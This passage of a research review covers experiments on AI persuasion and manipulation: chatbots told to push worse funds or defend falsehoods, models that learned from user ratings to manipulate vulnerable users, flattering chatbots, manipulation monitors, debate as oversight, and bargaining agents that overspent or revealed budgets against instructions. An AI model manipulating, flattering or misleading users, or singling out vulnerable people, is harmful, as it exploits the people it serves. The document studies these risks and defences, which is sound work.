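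The list of tactics made no clear difference. With only about 40 people for each assistant and type of decision, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which had more than 10,000 participants in three countries, also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A company can therefore build a manipulative assistant without knowing any psychology, just by telling a capable model what it wants customers to choose. A regulator who searched the company's instructions for known manipulative tactics might find none.

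Participants in this experiment acted for an imaginary user and bought nothing, so they may have cared less than they would about their own money. Some people also moved towards worse options after talking to the neutral assistant. Participants seemed less likely to notice the manipulation in emotional conversations than in financial ones, which suggests that people expect a sales pitch when they shop but not when they ask for comfort.

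### Choosing the worse of two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid people according to how their investments turned out. Each investor first decided how much of her income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment but only 3% at the end. An investor who paid in 100 units each time kept

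- with fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18
- with fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

before market growth, which multiplied both figures equally. For someone who paid in 45 units, the figures were 39.13 and 37.83, so fund A was better. The right choice depended on the amount invested but not on what the market did or how much risk the investor liked. Anyone who chose the other fund had simply made a mistake.

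Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Others chatted with an adviser who was trying to sell them one of the two.

| Share choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted | Chatbot | Chatbot provided by a bank | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better fund | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| The worse fund | 34% | 35% | 49% |

When researchers asked the same model a neutral question, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. It could have helped nearly everyone, but whether it did depended on its instructions.

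Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose. They followed the chatbot just as much as investors who knew of no such interest, perhaps partly because they did not know which fund earned the bonus and so could not tell which way to correct. They could still have ignored the advice, but few did. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots led more people to select sponsored products, and labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. Together with the coin-jar experiment, in which people discounted biased human advice too little, this suggests that disclosure is a weak protection against a persuasive seller.

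The human advisers were ordinary participants, who earned £2.50 if they made the sale. Greubel and colleagues also tried a smaller group of people who said they worked as financial advisers, and who did better than the amateurs but worse than the chatbot. The reason the chatbot did better is less clear. It used much the same arguments as people did, at greater length. Ratings of each conversation's persuasiveness explained much of the gap, but GPT-5 mini produced those ratings, and it had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations.

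The main weakness of the experiment is that choosing the wrong fund lost an investor less than 10 pence on average. Someone with her life savings at stake might have checked the sums. But savers often pay little attention to a fee that looks trivial each year, even though it adds up over decades.

A seller could also mislead people by tampering with what an honest assistant reads. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers used artificial decisions with known right answers, planted false sources, and told the assistant to slant what it found. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points when people made the decisions and by up to 28 points when AI agents made them, so delegating the decision to an agent reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

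### AI against professional persuaders

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI systems with expert persuaders rather than amateurs. The AI systems changed people's minds more than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

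A donor who is persuaded by good reasons hasn't been harmed, but a more persuasive model may also be less honest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring the message to each person added little. This is reassuring if the worry is that a model might find each person's weak spot, but the study covered only political opinions. A weak spot such as loneliness may matter more in a friendship than in a political argument.

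Romance fraud relies on friendships that a ten-minute conversation cannot reproduce. Gilad Gressel, Rahul Pankajakshan and colleagues came closer in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). For a week, 22 participants exchanged text messages with a human and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was an AI. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten participants (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported trusting the AI agent more.

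Six extra people are weak evidence for how much better AI is, and 22 participants are too few to show what sort of person complied. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. The study does show that an AI agent can keep up a believable friendship for a week. Niamh's operation took two months, most of it spent on the kind of small talk this agent handled well.

### Advisers who are always wrong

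People might protect themselves by noticing which advisers are usually right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was right about all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

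The result depended on whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| The participant was | Learned the correct answers? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
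| Sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with about 120 students each, and the last two from one with 420. The researchers estimate that unsure participants would have changed their answer about 40% of the time anyway. The lower half of the table is therefore more striking, because participants there had given the right answer with 95% confidence on average. Among those who did not learn the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked nearly half out of a right answer in a few minutes of chat. They had been warned that the adviser might be wrong and told to think critically.

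People who learned the correct answers noticed that the consistently wrong adviser was unreliable, rating its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet most of the unsure ones followed it anyway. They also could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. This difference matters because a client can reasonably keep listening to an adviser who is sometimes mistaken, but should leave one who is working against her.

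Trust in AI started high and fell only when people learned that it had been wrong. People are least likely to learn this where the damage is greatest. Someone who chooses the wrong pension may not find out for 30 years. A swindler can also supply false feedback, as Niamh did with the profits that appeared in Holder's wallet.

The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. Across all conversations, 83% of people advised by AI ended up with its answer, compared with 65% of those advised by a human. On the final question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and only 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For AI, the figures were 78% and 63%. Human advisers were worst at defending answers they thought were false, which may be one of the natural protections against human liars. Arguing for a falsehood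 seems to hamper AI less, although this difference between humans and AI could be due to chance.

Even the AI had trouble defending some falsehoods. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubled in size every day for ten days reached half its final size. The correct answer is day nine. When the adviser had to argue for day five, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. A falsehood that the customer can check with simple logic is therefore poorly suited to fraud, but few claims about investments can be checked that way.

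### Who is easier to sway

Jones and colleagues also found that participants who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered questions on those subjects better, but they were no better at resisting false arguments about them.

Both findings are weaker than they sound. An increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition lowered the adviser's success by only 3.9 percentage points, so someone one standard deviation above average would be about 8 points harder to persuade than someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, among the confident students, learning the correct answers produced a 46-point difference between the reliable and unreliable advisers. Students also rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".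 The expertise finding therefore suggests that a physics course does not protect a student from a bad argument about physics, but it provides little evidence about experts such as professors.

Confidence helped participants only when their answer was right. An adviser arguing for a falsehood was at almost no disadvantage with people who were 50% sure of their answer, but at a disadvantage of about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. Confidence is a poor guide to when to resist persuasion, though, because participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

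Shutong Fan, Lan Zhang and Xiaoyong Yuan looked at susceptibility in another way in *When AI Persuades* (2026). Their 205 participants saw AI answers with explanations and rated how much they trusted them. Some answers were correct, with honest explanations. Others were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. The researchers measured how far trust fell from the first kind to the second:

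fall in trust = trust in correct answers − trust in wrong answers

A large fall in trust between correct and wrong answers is good. Suppose that Anna rates her trust in correct answers at 6 out of 7 and in wrong answers at 3, while Ben rates his at 6 and 5.5. Anna's trust falls by 3 points, but Ben's falls by only 0.5 because he did not notice that anything was wrong, so he is more susceptible.

Most participants resembled Ben, and on average they trusted the wrong answers nearly as much as the correct ones. Participants trusted the wrong answers most when the explanations looked like an expert's, with authoritative evidence and a neutral tone. Someone watching for pressure and flattery would miss these. The drop in trust from correct to wrong answers was smallest among younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI a great deal.

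The age result contradicts the stereotype that older people are more gullible, but it fits complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, in which younger adults more often report losing money. It has two likely weaknesses. Older people who volunteer for online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. The measure also relies on what people say about trust, and someone who trusted nothing at all would show no fall either. The second weakness probably does not explain the result, since the people who trusted AI most were among the most susceptible.

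Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) that phishing emails written by AI deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. The experiment shows that the threat is real, but it had no younger volunteers or human-written emails for comparison, so it does not show that age or AI made the threat worse.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In these experiments, researchers told the AI what to push. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, tested whether a model would learn to manipulate without such instructions. They trained models to earn good ratings from users simulated by other AI models. Some of these users rewarded harmful behaviour. For instance, a user struggling with drug addiction might give a high rating to a chatbot that encouraged him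 to take the drug again.

Suppose that 2 users in 100 would give a manipulative answer a good rating and the other 98 would give it a bad one. A model that had to treat everyone alike would get better ratings by staying honest. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a model that can tell the two groups apart gets good ratings from all 100 by manipulating the 2 and behaving well with the other 98.

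Williams and colleagues found that models learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A tester who talked to such a model as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong. Extra safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

The users were simulations designed to reward bad behaviour, and the models were small by today's standards. Later evidence supports parts of the argument. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues showed that real people reward flattery. Their experiments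 involved 1,604 people, some of whom used a chatbot to discuss a real quarrel. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

So the incentive exists outside the simulation. But the GPT-4o update flattered users in general, and Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings. The most worrying part of the 2024 result is that a model learned to pick out the few vulnerable users, and neither case shows this.

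Less flattery does not necessarily mean less manipulation. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an adviser that opened with flattery was more likely to succeed, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5. But when it had to defend a falsehood, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

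### People whom the experiments leave out

The people who may need protection most are largely missing from this research. The fitness tracker experiment excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness. Greubel and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the same comprehension question twice, which removed the people who understood the investment least. Three of the four experiments on advisers that gave wrong advice used students with an average age of about 21. Researchers have good reasons for these choices, since it would be wrong to test manipulative AI on someone with dementia.

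Averages over such volunteers can hide severe harm to a few people. If 2% of the population were defenceless against a tactic and everyone else were immune, a sample of 233 would contain about five defenceless people, split between the assistants. The average effect would be too small to detect, even if the researchers had not screened out those five.

The excluded groups may not always do worse than the people tested. People with dementia probably would in at least one respect. Finding out that the adviser had been wrong protected the students best, and someone who cannot remember the last four conversations cannot learn from them. But a dense argument about fund fees might have no effect on a person who cannot follow it. That person may be in more danger from kind daily phone calls, which none of these experiments tested on such people.

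Robots can influence children even when they don't influence adults. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer, Robin Read and colleagues asked people to match the lengths of lines while small robots sitting beside them gave wrong answers. Adults ignored the robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% right when they were alone but 75% with the robots, and about three quarters of their mistakes copied the robots' answers. The robots had this influence although they could not argue or make friends, and a study of adults alone would have missed it.

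There is only indirect evidence about people in crisis. The students who were unsure of their answers were about as easy to lead towards a falsehood as towards the truth. Someone who has just lost a husband or a job may also be unsure about many things, but students' responses to exam questions are a poor guide to how a grieving person would respond.

Researchers could learn more about AI manipulation without harming anyone by adapting the experiment in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023). Lei Yu, Gary Mottola and colleagues contacted 644 people, whose average age was about 85, in the name of an invented government agency. About one in six responded without voicing any suspicion. The callers were human and took no money. Repeating the experiment with an AI caller, and a human one for comparison, would measure the danger to very old people far better than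 another experiment on students.

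## Experiments on warnings, training and other aids to the user

Some protections leave the decision with the user but try to improve it, for instance by warning that a chatbot may be biased. They cost little and, unlike a payment hold, don't overrule anyone. But their benefits are easy to overrate. Suppose that, without an aid, 60 of 100 people follow bad advice and 80 of 100 follow good advice. If an aid cuts the first number to 30 and leaves the second at 80, it has made people better at telling good advice from bad. If the second number also falls, to 50, the aid has largely made people distrustful. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes if the AI in their experiment always misleads. Distrust would have been enough to protect someone like Holder. It serves people who have nobody else to ask less well, because they lose the most when they reject good advice.

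### A four-sentence warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may serve aims other than informing the user, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

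Participants then talked with an AI model instructed to change their minds. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The AI argued against the participant's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

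Without a warning, attitudes moved towards the AI's side by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by about 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. The effect was clear in the first experiment and borderline in the second. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they found a modest reduction of 2.1 points.

In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the AI would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. This may be because anyone can tell within a few lines which side a political argument is on. Investors who know that an adviser earns a bonus, but not on which fund, might benefit more from being told the fund.

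The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and a drop of more than about 2.4 is unlikely. This is encouraging but only indirect evidence of discernment, because every AI in these experiments was trying to persuade. We don't know whether people would also have discounted a balanced answer after reading the warning.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only politics. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Earlier experiments offer some support for this, since students who knew that an adviser might be wrong still followed its advice, as did investors who knew that a bank had an interest in their choice. A voter who distrusts a chatbot can fall back on her own values, but an investor who distrusts an adviser still has to work out which fund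 is cheaper. A warning gives her a reason to doubt the adviser but not the skill to compare the funds herself, so warnings probably help least where the capability gap is widest.

The results may also be too favourable because Orchinik and Rand excluded 456 of their 3,916 recruits for failing checks meant to catch inattentive participants and bots. This is normal practice, but people who skim instructions are also the most likely to skip a warning. The study reports no results by age or education.

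### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Training is meant to give people more understanding than a warning can. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people play the part of a language model being trained. They first guess the next word in a text, and an error score rises when they guess badly. They then copy example answers to questions. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers and earn a reward for picking the better one. Along the way, they see how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

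The experiment had 274 American participants. Roughly half spent about 15 minutes on the exercise, while the others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel and marked certain hotels as "Featured".

The exercise reduced the odds that a chatbot succeeded by 42%. If half of people would have given in without the exercise, about 37% would give in after it. The estimate is very imprecise, since the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands.

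It is unclear why the exercise worked. Those who did it rated their knowledge of AI higher, at 55 out of 70 compared with 51 in the video group. But neither these ratings nor trust in AI predicted who gave in. The questionnaire may have measured confidence more than knowledge. Students who rated their own knowledge of physics highly were likewise no better at resisting bad arguments about it. The examples of manipulation may also have simply acted as a warning, in which case a four-sentence warning might have worked about as well. Testing this would require a third group that saw only a warning.

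People who had done the exercise were less likely to agree to each of the three requests, including the charity's. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61). This is weak evidence because the payments were imaginary and the groups were small.

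Participants received $12 an hour. Outside an experiment, people who volunteer for 15 minutes of training about AI are likely to be careful already. A school or a bank could require the training for everyone, but nobody has yet shown that its effect lasts beyond the session.

### An adviser with a good record

People can also learn whom to trust by finding out how earlier advice turned out. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback protected students against advisers that were always wrong. But it made confident students more vulnerable to an adviser that had been right four times and then argued against their correct answer.

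The students learned from feedback which adviser to trust, but they did not get better at judging individual arguments. Feedback therefore works well against an incompetent adviser, but a deceptive adviser can exploit it by being reliable at first.

Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with an AI adviser was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. Someone who wants a second opinion might be safer asking only for the answer, but would then have no reasoning to check.

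### Alerts during the conversation

A monitor is a separate program that reads a conversation as it happens and alerts the user to manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one in the form of a cartoon dog that barks at suspicious replies. 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering her or claiming to have human memories. After each of these replies, the user chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. She could also flag any reply she thought manipulative.

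| Help the user received | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert that the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible live alert clearly reduced how often users followed the chatbot. With 30 people in each group, the true reduction could be from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The alert that required a reply seemed to reduce this less, but the difference between the two alerts could be due to chance.

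The most convincing result comes from a choice of hotel in which the chatbot praised one that cost more and had worse ratings than a nearby alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable alert. In other cases, following the chatbot was less clearly a mistake, since a suggestion that comes with flattery may still be a good one.

The table also shows a gap between recognising manipulation and resisting it. The people who most resisted it flagged hardly any more replies than those without help, and afterwards they did not report having noticed more manipulation. Perhaps they saw no need to flag a reply that the dog had already barked at. But the gap also appeared among people who scored well on a test of spotting misinformation. They flagged more replies, yet followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else. An alert just before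 a choice may work because it makes people look at the hotel's ratings again, whether or not they think they are being manipulated.

If so, live alerts could help people who are bad at recognising manipulation, whereas a briefing relies on them to apply what they have learned. People with more trust in AI followed the chatbot more often and noticed less manipulation, which suggests that those who most need an alert may be the least likely to install one.

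The monitor also raised false alarms. In the group that could dismiss the alerts, the dog barked at about 13 of the 28 replies, and about four of these were not meant to be manipulative. It missed just over one of the ten that were. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, but researchers found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of the supposedly harmless replies, so nearly a third of all the alerts were probably false. The main results count only choices that followed manipulation, so they don't show whether false alarms put people off good suggestions. With this many false alarms, people might start to ignore the alerts over months of use.

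*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with a more detailed monitor. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot about a topic they were unsure of, while it secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief, for example in favour of taking big risks with money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every manipulative reply, including those before the notice, had a label underneath naming the kind of pressure. Users could click to see the phrase in question and the hidden aim it might serve.

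People without the monitor moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the harmful belief. Those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. A real monitor would probably be less effective, because this one's labels came from a plan in which the chatbot wrote down its tactic before each reply. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of false alarms.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while an AI classifier's labels matched theirs little more often than chance would predict. The researchers who checked the *AI Watchdog* conversations agreed much more often, probably because that chatbot had instructions to manipulate in obvious ways. Monitors may therefore detect crude manipulation long before they can detect subtle manipulation. The chatbot in the DISARM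 experiment also had instructions to back off when people resisted, but Niamh became threatening instead.

The monitor lowered people's belief in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, but it lowered their intention to act on the chatbot's advice by less. People simply carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards the harmful belief, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. No group used the monitor with an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people became more discerning.

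The experiment also provides little evidence about the least capable users, because about 84% of participants had attended at least some college. In a trial of an earlier version, 12 people who all had or were studying for a degree found a permanent panel of details overwhelming, and Smith and colleagues removed it. Some people might be able to use only a single label, but the experiment tested the whole package, so it does not show how effective a label would be alone.

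A monitor also has to serve the user's interests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that their dog changed people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, so a company with other aims could use the same method to steer people. A monitor that reads every message could also identify which users are easiest to influence. The researchers want independent auditors to check such monitors, and want the software to run on the user's own device.

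### Two AI systems and a judge

A user who has been alerted to a flaw in an argument still has to find the better answer. Debate is meant to supply that answer too. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that each side will expose the other's errors, as in the theory of competing advisers.

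Early results were promising when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped judges find the truth, whereas one might fear that a more persuasive AI arguing alone would mislead them. But a program confirmed which quotations from the story were genuine, so the debaters could not fake them.

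In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no private information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to everyday advice, where the debaters were more capable but had no secret text. The experiments involved 507 people and questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to choose between two claims about American policy on them. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The AI model Claude Opus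 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

After reading a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but with only about 90 people in the debate group, their final accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

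Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave confident judges' votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was a useful signal here, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Judges who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, but this could be due to chance.

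Someone who cannot follow a debate might ask an AI assistant to judge it, but the results for AI judges suggest that this would often fail. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%. Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, did worst, with its accuracy dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%. This shows that a weak judge can be less accurate after hearing both sides, although a small model is a poor stand-in for a person with little schooling.

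Panels of AI judges did not reliably solve this problem. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer during discussion. They were at least as likely to switch when their original answer was right as when it was wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

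Debate is at least meant to improve discernment, because the judge has to accept one side's case as well as reject the other's. But a user benefits only if someone arranges for an opponent to take part. A company selling a fund has no reason to arrange this, and Niamh did not arrange it either.

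## Experiments in which AI agents bargain and buy for people

After a warning or a debate, the less capable person still has to make the decision. An AI agent can decide and act for her, so someone who cannot haggle or read a contract would only need an agent that can. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, people likewise keep their share of influence only if their AI is as capable as their opponents'. Researchers have tested what happens when a person's agent is less capable than the other side's.

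### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

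Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which determined who got what. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees did not know this. Because the same people offered the same items in every market, Anthropic could compare how each person and each item fared under the two models.

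| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Very unlikely |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Satisfaction with a deal, out of 7 | 0.2 points higher | Easily |
| Fairness of a deal (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 against 4.06 | Easily |

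The price differences are large for items that cost $20 on average. People in the real market made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, worse prices alone would cost a Haiku user about $14 on roughly $116 of trade. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Buyers and sellers were not paired at random, so part of the average difference may come from Opus finding better trading partners rather than bargaining better.

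The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They answered after seeing the results of all four markets side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one deal. But 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, and an average fairness rating near 4 could come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Some employees may also have noticed a difference of a few dollars and not cared, because the money was a gift and the buyer was a colleague.

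Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. In this market, people could not make up for a weaker model by giving it better instructions.

The volunteers work for an AI company, so they are probably more comfortable with AI agents than most people. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and because it sells both, it has a commercial interest in finding that the more capable one gets better deals. It published its data and full statistical results, so others can check them. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment bargained for themselves, so the results show that a weak agent is worse than a strong one, but not whether it is better than having no agent.

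### When one side has the better agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger purchases. A buying agent and a selling agent haggled over cars, electronics and houses for up to 30 rounds. Both knew the product's list price, and the buyer also knew its user's budget while the seller knew the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles. To measure the effect of unequal agents, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as strong and three other models as weak, and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

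| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from the list price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% |
| Weak | Strong | 3% to 5% |
| Strong | Weak | 11% to 17% |

If these figures held for a $30,000 car, the weakest buying agent would cost its user about $900 extra. Sellers lost more than buyers from having a weak agent. They received 7% to 14% less, and their profits would fall by a larger percentage because the goods still cost them the same.

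In this simulation, the seller's choice of agent affected the price more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buying agents got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was buying, its discount varied by 14.9 points depending on which agent was selling. A customer who pays for a better agent may therefore gain less than a company that does the same.

Some buying agents also agreed to spend more than their users' budgets. The worst, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, did so in nearly 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened only when the budget was below the list price, so the users at risk were those who could not afford the product. Agents with larger budgets bargained less hard. Many also told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and the seller then sometimes asked for more than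 the list price and got it.

The simulation used simple instructions and models that are now old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) that more recent models are better at finding deals that benefit both sides, but also take more from weaker opponents. They had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games in which agents divided items, negotiated a treaty or chose which public projects to fund. They ranked the models by a rating based on which models' answers people preferred.

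Both findings can be true. Suppose two modest agents reach a deal worth 100 and split it evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, finds a deal worth 120 and takes 75 of it, the total rises by 20 but the weaker agent's user loses 5. Zhang and colleagues found that the shift from fair to exploitative play already happens within the range of today's leading models. A gap in capability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two, which suggests that the rules of a negotiation can protect the weaker side. Giving a model more computing time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining, so a user could not count on closing the gap by letting a cheap agent reason for longer.

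Results from other experiments differ on how much a model's capability affects the deal it gets. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also reports that stronger models consistently got more out of weaker ones. But when AI agents bargained over supply contracts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which company made a model was a more reliable predictor of who would do better than the model's capability rank. The biggest influence on how agents divided the gain was how patient their instructions told them to be. Instructions may have mattered more here than in Anthropic's market because delay was costly, so an agent in a hurry had to make concessions.

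A patient agent costs no more than an impatient one, so patience might help people who can only afford a weak model, but the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. A company can test many settings over thousands of sales, while a customer who buys one car has no way to find out which works.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests that current agents do not yet use all of their potential advantage. They could usually infer what the other side wanted, but rarely used this to trade concessions over several turns. Opening offers had more influence on the result. In Anthropic's market, for example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and settled for $35. If future agents learn to use what they infer about an opponent, the gap between strong and weak agents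 could widen.

### A rental market before and after assistants

These experiments leave out people who have no agent. In the model of hidden fees, they pay more when others learn to avoid a fee. Huang and Xiao tested this prediction in a simulated car-rental market, where AI models played both the customers and the sellers.

Sellers advertised cars for about $70 a day, although renting one out cost them $80. They made up the difference with two fees hidden in a twenty-clause agreement. One, of up to $15, applied if the renter did not refuel the car before returning it. The other, of up to $12, was for an optional extra that the seller had preselected and the renter could cancel online before a deadline. A software assistant could help with the cancellation, but only the renter could refuel the car.

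The experiment then worked in four steps:

1. Six sellers and 200 renters traded for eight periods without any assistants.
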